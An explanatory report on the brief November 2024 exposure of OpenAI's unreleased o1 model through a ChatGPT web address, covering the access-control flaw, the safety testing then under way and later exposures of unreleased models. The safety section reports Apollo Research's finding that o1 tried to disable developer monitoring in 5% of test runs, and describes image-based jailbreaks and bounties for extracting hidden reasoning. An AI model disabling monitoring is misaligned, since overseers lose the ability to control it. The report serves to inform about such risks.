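# The brief exposure of OpenAI's unreleased o1 model through a ChatGPT web address, November 2024

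## What was the unreleased o1 model, and how did users reach it?

In early November 2024, users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, discovered that they could open an unreleased model by changing the model name in a web address. The model was the full version of o1, which paying users had only been able to use as a preview. Those who found the full version used it for about two hours, according to the main press account, and posted its answers on the social network X before OpenAI blocked access.

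### The model and its preview

o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, meaning a language model that its developer trains to work through a problem at length before answering. The working that such a model writes on the way to its answer is its chain of thought. GPT-4o, the standard model in ChatGPT at the time, started on its reply straight away. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results and so strengthens whatever habits produced them. Under it o1 learned to split hard steps into easier ones, to catch its own mistakes and to drop an approach that was getting nowhere. Its accuracy rose with the amount of this training. It also rose with the time the model spent on each question, so users paid for better answers by waiting: Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought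 models*, relayed OpenAI's guidance that a request might take anything from a few seconds to several minutes.

ChatGPT showed users a summary of the chain of thought, written by the model, and hid the raw text. OpenAI wanted to keep the option of monitoring the raw text, for instance for signs that a model was manipulating a user. Such monitoring only works if the company does not train the model to make that text look acceptable, and OpenAI did not want to show customers unpolished text. It also cited competitive advantage as a reason for hiding it.

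OpenAI brought out o1 through a staged release, giving the model to successively wider groups, with testing and observation between the steps. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, had early access to a research version before the public release began on September 12, 2024. That day, in *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview*, OpenAI (2024) announced o1-preview, an early version of o1, and o1-mini, a smaller model that cost 80% less and did best at coding. Neither could browse the web or accept files or images.

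Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus and Team plans got both models that day, with weekly caps of 30 messages for o1-preview and 50 for o1-mini. Five days later, OpenAI raised the caps to 50 a week for o1-preview and 50 a day for o1-mini. Business and university customers were to get access in the second week. Among outside developers, only those in the top usage tier, which Willison said required at least $1,000 in past spending, could build on the models. OpenAI planned to loosen their limits "after additional testing" and to give free users o1-mini later. Full o1 was still in development, and OpenAI gave no release date.

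Its existence was no secret, though. On the day of the preview OpenAI also published test results for the unfinished model, next to those of o1-preview and GPT-4o:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), % correct on a single try | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| Codeforces (programming contests), percentile among human competitors | 11 | 62 | 89 |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions), % correct on a single try | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
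| MMMU (questions that include images), % correct on a single try | 69.1 | no score | 78.2 |

The full model was much better than the preview at mathematics and programming, but only slightly better at science. When OpenAI took the majority vote of 64 answers on GPQA Diamond, the two were about level, with 78.3% for the preview and 78.0% for o1. OpenAI ran o1 at its highest computing setting unless it noted otherwise, so ChatGPT users could not count on the same results. Still, anyone who read the post in September knew roughly how strong the next model would be, and could tell from the MMMU score that it worked with images. Only a small circle of people could try it.

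On October 31, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and three colleagues took questions on Reddit. According to a summary on OpenAI's community forum, *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen* (2024), they promised full o1 soon and described it as noticeably better than the preview. The exposure came a day or two later.

### Two hours on a Friday

The earliest posts reproduced in the press are both dated November 2. TestingCatalog (2024), a site that tracks unannounced software features, printed one from the X account legit_rumors, which announced "o1 first contact" and shared credit with another user, Jaicraft39. TechRadar's *ChatGPT o1 model briefly escapes preview mode* (2024) reproduced the second post. Its writer also credited Jaicraft39 with the find, shared a link, tried the model on a picture and expected OpenAI to close the access quickly. Jaicraft39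 therefore has the best claim to having found it first. In *OpenAI's full o1 model reportedly handles images and 200K tokens*, published by The Decoder, Bastian credits three other X users, Tibor Blaho, Legit and Jimmy Apples, as sources for his report, not as discoverers. "Legit" is presumably the legit_rumors account.

The first users to reach the model did so deliberately. According to TestingCatalog, users were examining the raw responses that ChatGPT's servers returned and changing the "model slug", the short name the software uses to identify a model. Once someone had posted a working link, others could follow it without any technical skill.

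The screen showed only the name "ChatGPT", according to the TechRadar post, but the model's behaviour was a better clue to what users had opened. It accepted pictures, like GPT-4o, and reasoned at length, like o1-preview, but neither of those models did both. Users demonstrated this combination with a visual puzzle and a photograph of a SpaceX rocket launch.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s o1 model leaked on Friday and it is wild* is the main press account and the source of the claim that access lasted about two hours. Tangermann's *OpenAI Accidentally Leaked Its Upcoming o1 Model*, in the online magazine Futurism, repeats the figure from Tom's Guide, so it is not independent confirmation. TechRadar and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to release full version of its o1 "reasoning" model* (2024) both say "a few hours". That is broadly consistent with two hours, and access may not have ended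 for everyone at the same time. No outlet reported when the first attempt succeeded or when access closed, so the two-hour figure is an estimate, and Tom's Guide did not explain its basis.

The date of the exposure is even less certain. Tom's Guide and Futurism both put it on Friday, November 1, but the first posts are dated Saturday. Time zones could explain the difference, since 5 p.m. on Friday in California was midnight in Universal Time. If the exposure began on Friday evening in California, that would fit both the press accounts and the posts, but no source confirms it.

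The most widely shared example, an X post about the SpaceX photograph that Tom's Guide embedded, is dated Monday, November 4, which is too late for time zones to explain. The user may have saved the answer on Friday and posted it after the weekend, or copied it from someone else. A few accounts may also have kept their access for longer than the press believed. The first explanation is the simplest, but the post does not show when the model produced the answer.

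No one published a count of users. Futurism's headline described the model as leaking to "anyone" with the right address, while the article describes a number of users on X. The reports do not make clear whether the link worked for free accounts or only for subscribers who already had o1-preview. So few people posted results that the same names recur across the coverage, but anyone who used the link without mentioning it left no public trace, so only OpenAI's server logs could give the total.

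### How a web address could open the model

Bastian reported that users could reach the model by adding "?model=o1" to the end of ChatGPT's usual web address. The text after the question mark is a URL parameter, which passes a setting to the site. The name was easy to guess because subscribers already had "o1-preview" in their menu.

In outline, the browser opens ChatGPT with the named model selected. When the user sends a message, the browser passes it to OpenAI's servers along with the model's name. A server should then check which models the account may use and, if the named model is not among them, refuse the request or hand it to one that is. In early November, this access check evidently let the requests through, and o1 answered them. The model stayed on OpenAI's machines and users received only its answers, so OpenAI could cut off access without having to get anything back.

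Leaving o1 off the menu did not protect it, because the menu is part of the page in the user's own browser, and a user can send a request that the menu does not offer. The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation, tells developers to check permissions on the server at every request and never to rely on checks in the browser. It gives an example close to the o1 case, in which a bank customer changes the account number in a web address from 901 to 523. Unless the server checks that account 523 belongs to that customer, it will simply show the transactions. In OWASP's view, making such identifiers hard to guess is not enough, because a user who guesses correctly should still be refused access.

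The software fault is much the same as in the bank example, where a customer who types 523 sees another person's private records. But the ChatGPT users reached a product that their accounts did not yet include, and none of the reports mentions anyone's data being exposed.

OWASP calls this class of flaw broken access control. *Broken Access Controls*, a page on the website of its Cornucopia project, lists bypassing checks "by modifying the URL" as a common form. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), the latest edition of an OWASP list widely used by security teams, still ranks broken access control as the most serious risk to web applications. On average, 3.73% of the applications in the data had at least one of the 40 weaknesses in this category.

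It is harder to tell which of the 40 it was. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025*, a catalogue page from the American research organisation that maintains the standard list of software weaknesses, includes several that would have looked identical to a ChatGPT user. With "missing authorization", the server doesn't check permissions at all. With "incorrect authorization", it checks them but gets the answer wrong. With "incorrect permission assignment", the check works correctly, but somebody has given the permission to too many accounts.

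OpenAI published no cause, so the view that an access check failed is an inference. It is a strong one, because people without permission requested the model by name and got it. The only evidence of how the check failed is the company's short explanation, which suggests but does not prove that a permission was too broad.

### OpenAI's explanation

A spokesperson told Tom's Guide that OpenAI had been preparing "limited external access" to o1, had run into "an issue" and had fixed it. Futurism received the same statement and added it to its article as an update. Tom's Guide still wrote that OpenAI had not confirmed the model's identity. That is over-cautious, because the statement named o1, but OpenAI did not confirm that the model users tried was the version it meant to release.

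If the explanation is accurate, it accounts for the timing. To let a small outside group use a model through ChatGPT, a company has to connect it to the live service and write a rule about who may use it. Until the model is connected, typing its name into an address doesn't reach it. After that, people outside the group can get in if the rule is missing or too permissive. OWASP advises developers to deny access by default whenever an application exposes something new, so that forgetting a rule doesn't let people in. If OpenAI's servers had applied that default to o1, only an incorrect rule could have given the users access.

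In its statement, OpenAI did not describe the issue, say when the model was accessible, or say how many accounts reached it. It did not identify the outsiders for whom it was preparing access, who could have been safety testers, business customers or journalists. It also did not specify which checkpoint of o1 (a version saved at one point in training) was running, or whether the filters and monitoring planned for the release were already in place. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's own systems detected the opening or staff learned of it from posts on X.

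Altman's only public remark in the coverage was a post on X on November 2. He wrote "not that much longer hopefully!" and, in the next line, wondered how soon people would be calling for o2. TestingCatalog reproduced the post without the message he was answering, but he was clearly referring to the wait for o1. He did not mention that some users had already reached the model. OpenAI released it on December 5, 2024. The company's report on its safety testing, *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), has the same date.

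## What did users see, and how much of it did the released model confirm?

According to press coverage of the exposure, users got the model to describe a photograph of a SpaceX rocket launch, solve a visual puzzle, read a text conversation from a screenshot, solve a mathematics problem and take in a large data file. When OpenAI released o1 in December, the model accepted images, and the version for developers could handle very long inputs. The released model did not have the web search and data analysis that one outlet had reported in November.

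### The five examples

The widely shared X post about the SpaceX photograph pointed readers to the model's response, which described the parts of the picture step by step. Tom's Guide remarked on the detail about colour and motion and wrote that it "could be huge for AI image generation", although o1 only produces text. The user called the launch "recent", and OpenAI gives October 2023 as the end of o1's training knowledge, so the model was probably working from the picture itself rather than repeating a description it had learned. But GPT-4o could already describe photographs.

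The puzzle is a better test because the model had to work something out from the picture. Tom's Guide reported that the model solved it after thinking for nearly two minutes, but did not describe the puzzle or explain how anyone had checked the answer. The Neural Frontier's newsletter item *OpenAI’s o1 Model Was Leaked* later exaggerated the story, saying that the model solved several puzzles and took "several minutes" over each.

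TechRadar reported that the model could break down a screenshot of a text conversation and even reproduce its emojis, which suggests it read the image closely. Neither of the X posts that TechRadar reproduced mentions a conversation in its text, so it isn't clear who ran this test.

The remaining examples come from Tangermann. He mentioned "a complex math problem" but gave neither the problem nor the answer, and the Tom's Guide report he was following has no mathematics example. He also quoted a Reddit user who said the model had "managed to process a massive JSON dump" that was too long for o1-preview. JSON is a text format for storing data. The quotation doesn't give the size of the file, what the user asked about it or whether the answer was right. "Process" might mean only that ChatGPT accepted the text.

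### What the December release confirmed

OpenAI released o1 in ChatGPT during a livestream on December 5, 2024. According to Neowin, it replaced o1-preview for Plus and Team subscribers that day, and business and university customers were to get it a week later. Developers in the top usage tier got access from December 17 through the API, the interface that lets other software use the model. *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers* (OpenAI, 2024) describes the API model as "a new post-trained version" of the one in ChatGPT, meaning that it had gone through a different final round of training.

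The model users reached in November may have been a third version, so the December releases can show which reported features were real, but not how well the November model performed.

| Reported in November | o1 in ChatGPT on December 5 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Image input | Available | Available to developers from December 17 |
| 200,000-token context window | Limit unclear | 200,000 tokens for developers |
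| Data analysis | Not available | Added to o1 in ChatGPT in March 2025 |
| Web search | Not available | Full tool use came with later models in April 2025 |

Image input is the best-supported claim. TechRadar's *ChatGPT o1 goes live* (2024) reproduced OpenAI's launch post, which announced image uploads, and added that the model could transcribe handwriting and explain how a part fitted into a larger machine. VentureBeat (2024) described the model helping to design data centres from sketches. The December 17 version scored 71.0% on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures, and 77.3% on MMMU, which also has image questions. OpenAI had reported 78.2% on MMMU in September, so image input was evidently working by then, which makes the November screenshots plausible.

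The claim about length is harder to settle. TestingCatalog and The Decoder both reported a context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, of about 200,000 tokens (word pieces). That figure was right for o1 in the API, since OpenAI's developer documentation page for the model, *o1*, lists exactly 200,000 tokens, of which up to 100,000 can be output. The page for the earlier model, *o1 Preview*, lists 128,000, with at most 32,768 of output.

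ChatGPT has its own limits, though, which can be much lower. TestingCatalog compared the 200,000 tokens with the 32,000 available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers, which made the increase look sixfold, but the increase between the two models' API limits was a little over 50%. AI News' *$200 ChatGPT Pro and o1-full/pro, with vision, without API, and mixed reviews* (2024) gives the only figure for o1 in ChatGPT after the launch, 128,000 tokens, but it is weak evidence because it is a digest in which language models summarise online discussions. The digest mentions the figure together with "unlimited access", so the figure may apply only to ChatGPT Pro, the $200-a-month plan that OpenAI launched on the same day.

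The JSON example doesn't confirm the 200,000-token window either. A reasoning model's hidden reasoning shares the context window with the user's text, and OpenAI advised developers to set aside about 25,000 tokens for it, as Willison reported in September. If ChatGPT limited o1-preview to 32,000 tokens and counted the hidden reasoning, only about 7,000 would have been left for the file and the answer. A modest file could then have been too long for o1-preview, and the new model could have accepted it with a window far smaller than 200,000 tokens. Nobody reported testing the new model near that limit. Some users were reading the raw data that ChatGPT's servers returned, and they may have found the 200,000 figure there.

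The claim that the model could use tools was the least well confirmed. TechRadar wrote that data analysis and web search "were all there" in the exposed model, but gave no example of either. Tom's Guide wrote that the new model "will" be able to use them. When o1 launched a month later, Neowin reported that the team was still working on web browsing and file upload, and Digital Trends wrote that OpenAI planned to add both "in the coming months".

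Some of the tools took longer to arrive. In its *Model release notes* for January 31, 2025, OpenAI still called web search in o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, "an early prototype". According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, o1 gained data analysis with Python on March 18, 2025. OpenAI did not announce reasoning models that could use every tool in ChatGPT until April 16, 2025, when it introduced the newer o3 and o4-mini.

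TechRadar probably mistook a planned feature for a working one. Alternatively, the November version may have had tools that OpenAI switched off before launch, since TestingCatalog reported that the model could process file uploads. But TestingCatalog may have meant pictures, the only uploads that the published examples clearly show.

### The "full Chain of Thought"

The SpaceX post also said that "OpenAI full o1 Chain of Thought has native image capabilities". Tangermann took this to mean that the model had produced its "full 01 Chain of Thought" when a user asked about the photograph. If so, the exposure would have revealed the raw text of the model's reasoning, which OpenAI deliberately hid.

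The post doesn't quite make that claim. Its writer seems to use "full o1 Chain of Thought" as a name for the model, because they say it "has" image capabilities. In the next sentence, they tell readers to look at "the response".

ChatGPT's design also suggests that the step-by-step description in the post was the model's answer rather than a summary of its reasoning. In the System Card, OpenAI explained that a separate model wrote the summaries of o1's reasoning, and that ChatGPT did not yet generate them for questions with images. If the same was true in November, the user who uploaded the photograph would have seen only the answer. But OpenAI was describing the product as it stood in December, and an unfinished version could have behaved differently.

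The raw text of o1's reasoning also looks unlike anything described in the reports. OpenAI's System Card includes an example in which o1 considers whether to help with a university application, and it is full of guesses and clipped remarks such as "It's doping." Tom's Guide said the SpaceX response went through every element of the picture, which sounds like a finished answer.

Users had already confused the model's reasoning with ChatGPT's summaries of it. In *O1 Spotlight* (2024), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, someone testing the models in September posted text that ChatGPT had displayed and called it the model's "FULL thoughts". The text consists of short, neat paragraphs under headings such as "Charting invoicing trends", like ChatGPT's summaries.

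### How much better was it?

Several writers also judged the model's ability. Tom's Guide called it "even better than we expected". Flanders, in *OpenAI accidentally leaked its o1 model, and it looks incredible*, said two hours had been too short to try it properly, but thought it had received a "pretty substantial reasoning and coding buff". None of the five examples involves writing code.

A single genuine screenshot is enough to show that a model has a feature, such as the ability to describe images. But screenshots are poor evidence of reliability, because people tend to post the answers that impress them. If the model could solve a certain kind of puzzle only one time in five, ten attempts would still produce at least one success 89% of the time. Readers who saw only that success couldn't tell this model from one that never failed.

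OpenAI used a much stricter test in *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* to show the reliability of o1 pro mode, a setting that spends more computing power on each question. It counted a question as solved only if the model got it right in four attempts out of four. Riley Goodside, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's roundup *o1 Turns Pro*, had the impression that things which worked half the time on o1 worked 90% of the time in pro mode. At those rates, if each attempt were independent, o1 would pass the four-attempt test about 6% of the time and pro mode about 66%.

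The reports also don't describe anyone giving the SpaceX photograph to GPT-4o or the mathematics problem to o1-preview for comparison. The Reddit user compared the new model with o1-preview only on how much text it would accept. The thinking time on the puzzle is weak evidence of ability, because OpenAI treated shorter thinking as an improvement. The December 17 version of o1 used on average 60% fewer reasoning tokens than o1-preview.

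The coverage of the exposure mentions no failures by the model. Users quickly found some once o1 was widely available. Mowshowitz's roundup includes an example of o1 wrongly answering which of 9.8 and 9.11 is larger, and AI News called the first reviews mixed and mentioned "embarrassing bugs". The exposed model may well have had similar faults that went unreported, because few people used it, they had little time, and they were excited to have found it.

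At the launch, OpenAI announced the best-known figure for the improvement, that o1 made 34% fewer major errors than o1-preview on difficult real-world questions. The figure came from the company's own testing. Mowshowitz quotes the sentence that gives it, which begins "Our testing shows", and Neowin attributed the number to internal benchmarks. VentureBeat repeated it without mentioning who had done the testing. When OpenAI later reported that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1, it credited "evaluations by external experts".

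The 34% reduction is also relative, so it could mean going from 30 major errors in 100 answers to about 20, or from 3 to 2. The launch coverage did not give the starting rate. The figure is still better evidence than the screenshots, because OpenAI compared the two models and counted their errors. But OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders could not repeat the test without the questions and the definition of a major error.

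In OpenAI's other results, the size of the gain depended heavily on the task. The December 17 version scored 79.2% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 42.0% for the preview. On LiveBench's coding tests, it scored 76.6%, compared with 52.3% for the preview. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, it scored 42.6%, almost the same as the preview's 42.4%.

The System Card has a separate set of results for a near-final version of o1. On SimpleQA, that version answered 47% of questions correctly, compared with 42% for the preview, but the hallucination rate, OpenAI's measure of how often a model makes things up, was 44% for both. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, the hallucination rate fell from 23% for the preview to 20%. Users could easily have seen a big improvement if they tried the exposed model on a hard mathematics problem, but might have noticed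 very little if they asked it for facts.

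## How far had o1 been safety-tested when it was exposed?

OpenAI was partway through its safety testing of o1 when ChatGPT users reached the model. Outside testers worked on it from October until early December. OpenAI published the results on the day it released o1, and most of them probably describe later versions than the one users found.

### The testing calendar

In the System Card, OpenAI described two periods of red teaming, in which people try to draw harmful or faulty behaviour from a model. The first ran from early August to mid-September 2024, before and around the launch of the preview. The second, for full o1, ran from October to early December. If it began at the start of October, the exposure came about halfway through.

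OpenAI gave the red teamers a series of checkpoints "at different stages of training and safety mitigation maturity", rather than one finished model. Mitigations are the safety training, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to a model, so some of these checkpoints had less protection than the version the public later got.

OpenAI also ran its own tests under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for judging whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The tests covered cybersecurity, persuasion, the ability to act without human help, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI tested o1 throughout its development and did "a final sweep" before the launch. The exposure came five weeks before the launch, so the final sweep had almost certainly not happened yet.

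Members of the public could take part in one set of outside tests. Gray Swan (2024), a company that runs contests to break AI safeguards, announced that it would add "OpenAI's o1 models" to its arena on October 29, three days before the exposure. It also offered $1,000 in bounties for getting o1 to reveal its hidden chain of thought. The models were probably o1-preview and o1-mini, which were already on sale to developers.

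### Who was the access for?

The "limited external access" OpenAI said it was preparing does not closely match the access red teamers had, though the phrase sounds like a reference to them. Red teamers had been using o1 since October, so in November OpenAI would have been preparing access for an additional group. OpenAI also says they reached the model through the API or a "sampling interface" (presumably a basic tool for sending prompts and collecting answers), neither of which explains why o1 was available in ChatGPT.

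The government institutes and METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, are also unlikely candidates. Their tests had the model run long series of commands in a virtual computer, which requires the API or something like it.

OpenAI may have wanted a small group to try the product as customers would see it, including the image upload button, which would best explain why it used ChatGPT. The group may have included reviewers, since OpenAI was already discussing the model with journalists. Tom's Guide mentioned a briefing at which the company had called full o1 a significant improvement over the preview. Alternatively, OpenAI may have been preparing API access, and if the API and ChatGPT shared a permission system, a change meant for one could have opened the other.

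### Image input

Anyone who wanted to judge the model's safety on November 1 had to rely on OpenAI's *o1 System Card* from September, which covers o1-preview and o1-mini. Neither model could take images, so the published tests did not cover image input, the feature that users were most eager to try.

Images matter for safety because a user can put the dangerous part of a question in a picture and type something harmless next to it. A filter that reads only the typed text will find nothing wrong, and the model itself has to combine the two to recognise what the user wants. Gray Swan's *Multimodal Jailbreaks*, the rules for a contest on violence and self-harm, counts an entry only if the harmful answer depends on both the picture and the text.

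The December card has two sets of results on harmful requests with images:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's image-and-text test: avoided unsafe output | 99% | 96% |
| OpenAI's image-and-text test: answered harmless requests | 48% | 96% |
| Gray Swan arena: successful attacks with text | about 3.5% | 6% |
| Gray Swan arena: successful attacks with images and text | about 4% | 5% |
| Gray Swan arena: successful requests for malicious code | about 6% | 5% |

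In the first test, OpenAI gave each model requests that combined text and a picture, and software graded the answers. o1 gave unsafe answers about four times as often as GPT-4o, although still rarely. It also refused far fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o, which refused more than half of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, pointed out that these results are hard to interpret together, because a model can refuse fewer requests of both kinds by being less cautious. He wanted to know how many harmless requests o1 would refuse if OpenAI made it as strict as GPT-4o on harmful ones, but the system card does not include that comparison.

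The test was also narrow. OpenAI divided the image results into three categories: sexual exploitation, instructions for self-harm, and users' statements that they intended to harm themselves. The equivalent text results have 12 categories, including hate, extremist propaganda and advice on violent crime.

In the arena, people attacked the models by hand. For violence and self-harm, an attack succeeded if OpenAI's moderation software scored the answer at 0.8 or higher, so the success rate depended on how harmful the answers were as well as on whether the model refused. OpenAI attributed o1's higher attack success rates to its longer, more detailed answers once someone got past its refusals. That explains the result but is not very reassuring, because a more detailed answer is also more useful to someone who wants to do harm.

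The 5% success rate is a share of attempts, not of attackers, and the contest rules allow unlimited interactions with the model. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, someone who made 20 would have a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from their failures, but the calculation shows how repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success.

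OpenAI also tested how well o1 could use images in virology, a dangerous field. On 350 multiple-choice questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio about troubleshooting virology experiments, o1 scored 59%, which OpenAI called "a meaningful uplift of 18%" over GPT-4o. This is the clearest sign in the card that letting a reasoning model use images could make it more dangerous as well as more useful.

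### What the US and UK institutes tested

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested o1 before its release and published their results afterwards. They did not say when they had access, so it isn't clear whether testing had begun when the model was exposed. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) stated that the version they tested lacked the full set of mitigations planned for the public release. It also had faults in calling tools and formatting its output, which staff worked around by changing their prompts and adding ways for the model to recover from errors.

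The institutes measured only what o1 could do in cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development. They warned readers not to treat the results as an indication that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". US AISI (2024) had also examined safeguards in its November report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but testing o1's safeguards would have had little point because OpenAI had not finished them.

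For the main cybersecurity test, the US institute used 40 challenges from public hacking competitions, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find hidden text. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge and could send up to 100 messages per attempt. o1 solved 45% of the challenges at least once, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the summary by US AISI and UK AISI, reports that o1 solved every challenge the other models did, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them could.

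A lead of four challenges out of 40 is small, though, given that the standard error on o1's score is about eight percentage points by the institutes' method. In the UK institute's results, o1 trailed the best comparison model. US AISI and UK AISI reported 79% for o1 and 90% for that model on challenges that the UK institute rated as suitable for a "technical non-expert".

Outside cryptography, the institutes found that o1 performed about as well as models already available. That suggests the exposure did not give users a dangerous new ability in the areas tested. But the faults in tool use probably lowered its scores, and the UK institute did not publish its findings on biology.

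### Which version did OpenAI test?

After the release, readers of the System Card noticed that o1 did worse than o1-preview on some of OpenAI's own tests. Given 12 attempts at each university-level hacking challenge, o1 solved 13% and o1-preview solved 25%. In a test based on data science competitions, with ten attempts at each, o1 won at least a bronze medal in 24% and o1-preview in 37%.

An OpenAI employee who posts on X as Roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, explained that some of the tests had used an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. Roon called the released o1 "better than the preview in every meaningful way" and did not know why the company had failed to explain this more clearly. Roon also wrote that progress was so fast that OpenAI had to produce more of these reports, and that the preparedness tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to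 show off its abilities.

Mowshowitz thought this made matters worse, because a company that wants to rule out dangerous abilities should test a model at least as capable as the one it releases. By Roon's account, OpenAI had tested a weaker one. Mowshowitz also objected that the card presented the results as those of o1. He asked OpenAI for comment on December 11 and had received no substantive answer by the afternoon of December 13.

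The original card was not completely silent on the point. In the version of December 5, OpenAI described the model in its preparedness tests as "near-final" and noted that METR had tested an earlier checkpoint. But it did not explain which of the other results came from which version. On December 19, OpenAI added a section that did:

| Who tested or used o1 | Version |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, for refusals, jailbreaks (attempts to get around refusals) and hallucinations | The version released on December 5 |
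| OpenAI, for the Preparedness Framework | A near-final checkpoint |
| Outside red teamers | A near-final checkpoint, after a series of earlier ones |
| METR | An earlier checkpoint |
| US and UK institutes | A pre-release version without the full mitigations |
| ChatGPT users in early November | Unknown |

Mowshowitz was therefore right that the preparedness tests used an older checkpoint, but wrong to believe the same of the refusal tests. He also wrongly assumed that METR had access to the full released model.

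OpenAI described the changes after the near-final checkpoint as small improvements in following instructions and formats, and decided that the earlier results still applied. But those improvements could have affected the scores. In the same card, OpenAI attributed o1's poor hacking results largely to the preview's better instruction-following. METR judged that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for instance because the model misused its tools. OpenAI published no new test results for the released version, though further tests might not have changed any risk rating.

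In April 2025, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relayed a Financial Times report in which a former OpenAI technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of final models. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

### How much did the timing matter?

OpenAI's eventual rating of o1 is the best reason to think the exposure mattered little. The company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the preparedness results, rated the model "medium" risk overall on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. It rated o1 medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. These ratings were the same as for o1-preview, which subscribers had been using for seven weeks when o1 was exposed. Under its Preparedness Framework,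 OpenAI could release any model that scored medium or below with its mitigations in place.

OpenAI also gave a medium rating to a "pre-mitigation" version of o1, a research model without the public version's additional safety training, so the rating did not depend on that training. On OpenAI's standard set of harmful text requests, the pre-mitigation version avoided unsafe answers at least 96% of the time in every category. The equivalent version of the preview did so only 57% of the time in one category, sexual exploitation. Even if the exposed model had missed the last stage of safety training, it might have refused most ordinary harmful requests.

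In biology, a medium rating meant that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat but could not make up for a novice's lack of laboratory skills. OpenAI gave six biology experts a week with the model, compared with the roughly two hours users had in November. All six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone for answering questions about biological threats.

Some of the most worrying results also came from conditions that ChatGPT users didn't have. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave o1 a goal, told it to pursue that goal at all costs and let it run commands on a computer. When o1 found that its developers wanted something else and were monitoring it, it tried to switch off the monitoring 5% of the time. Nothing users posted in November suggests that the exposed model could run commands in this way.

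But the rating came a month after the exposure. OpenAI had not finished the tests that would justify releasing the model when users reached it, so the later result shows only that the company was lucky or had guessed correctly. OpenAI also warned that its preparedness tests give only a lower bound on risk, because users may find better ways to draw out a model's abilities than testers did.

The mitigations mattered more for the most dangerous questions than for ordinary ones. Biologists comparing answers about creating biological threats judged the pre-mitigation o1 more accurate than a human expert 75% of the time. OpenAI could not calculate an overall figure for the versions with mitigations because they consistently refused questions about some stages of the process. If the exposed checkpoint had not yet been trained to refuse those questions, a user could have obtained answers that the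 December model would not give.

OpenAI's filters and monitoring are a protection separate from the model and run on the company's servers. Since users went through ChatGPT, its usual moderation software was probably checking their messages. It is not known whether the software also checked the pictures they sent to o1, or whether OpenAI had already added the stronger monitoring for weapons and persuasion that it described in December. None of the examples users published involved a harmful request, but OpenAI did not say in its statement whether it had reviewed the unpublished conversations.

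## How does it compare with later exposures of unreleased models?

In April 2026, outsiders reached unreleased models at two AI companies. A small online group used Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and some users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, briefly found GPT-5.5 in their menus. The Mythos case was more serious than the Codex or o1 exposures because Anthropic was limiting access to keep a dangerous ability away from attackers.

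### Using a model and having a copy of it

All three cases were hosted exposures, meaning unintended access to a model that stays on its operator's servers. The operator can end such access by cancelling a key or correcting a permission. Until then, every message passes through those servers, so the operator can filter requests and keep records.

In a weight leak, outsiders get the files containing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing the model with approved researchers, and Meta could not recall the copies.

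After a company cuts off access to a hosted model, users still have the answers they received, and whatever they posted stays public. This hardly matters for a description of a rocket launch, but a program the model wrote to break into computers will keep working until someone repairs the flaw it exploits.

A rival can also copy some of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company document of that name, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them brings a real improvement in high-risk areas such as hacking. A script collecting 30 transcripts an hour could gather that many in two weeks, but people typing into ChatGPT for two hours could not realistically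 have come close. There is no sign that anyone attempted distillation in any of the three cases.

Companies guard a model's weights separately, so outsiders can use the model without getting any closer to the weights. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to the weights, and it limits how fast data can leave its systems, so very large files are slow to steal. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic does not claim these protections would stop a sophisticated insider or a government's best hackers.

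### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and withheld it from general release because it was so good at hacking. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in testing, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also wrote working programs to exploit them. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could set it to work overnight and have a working exploit by morning.

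The company therefore offered the model only through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to give defenders time to fix their software before attackers had anything similar. The programme had 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations also got access.

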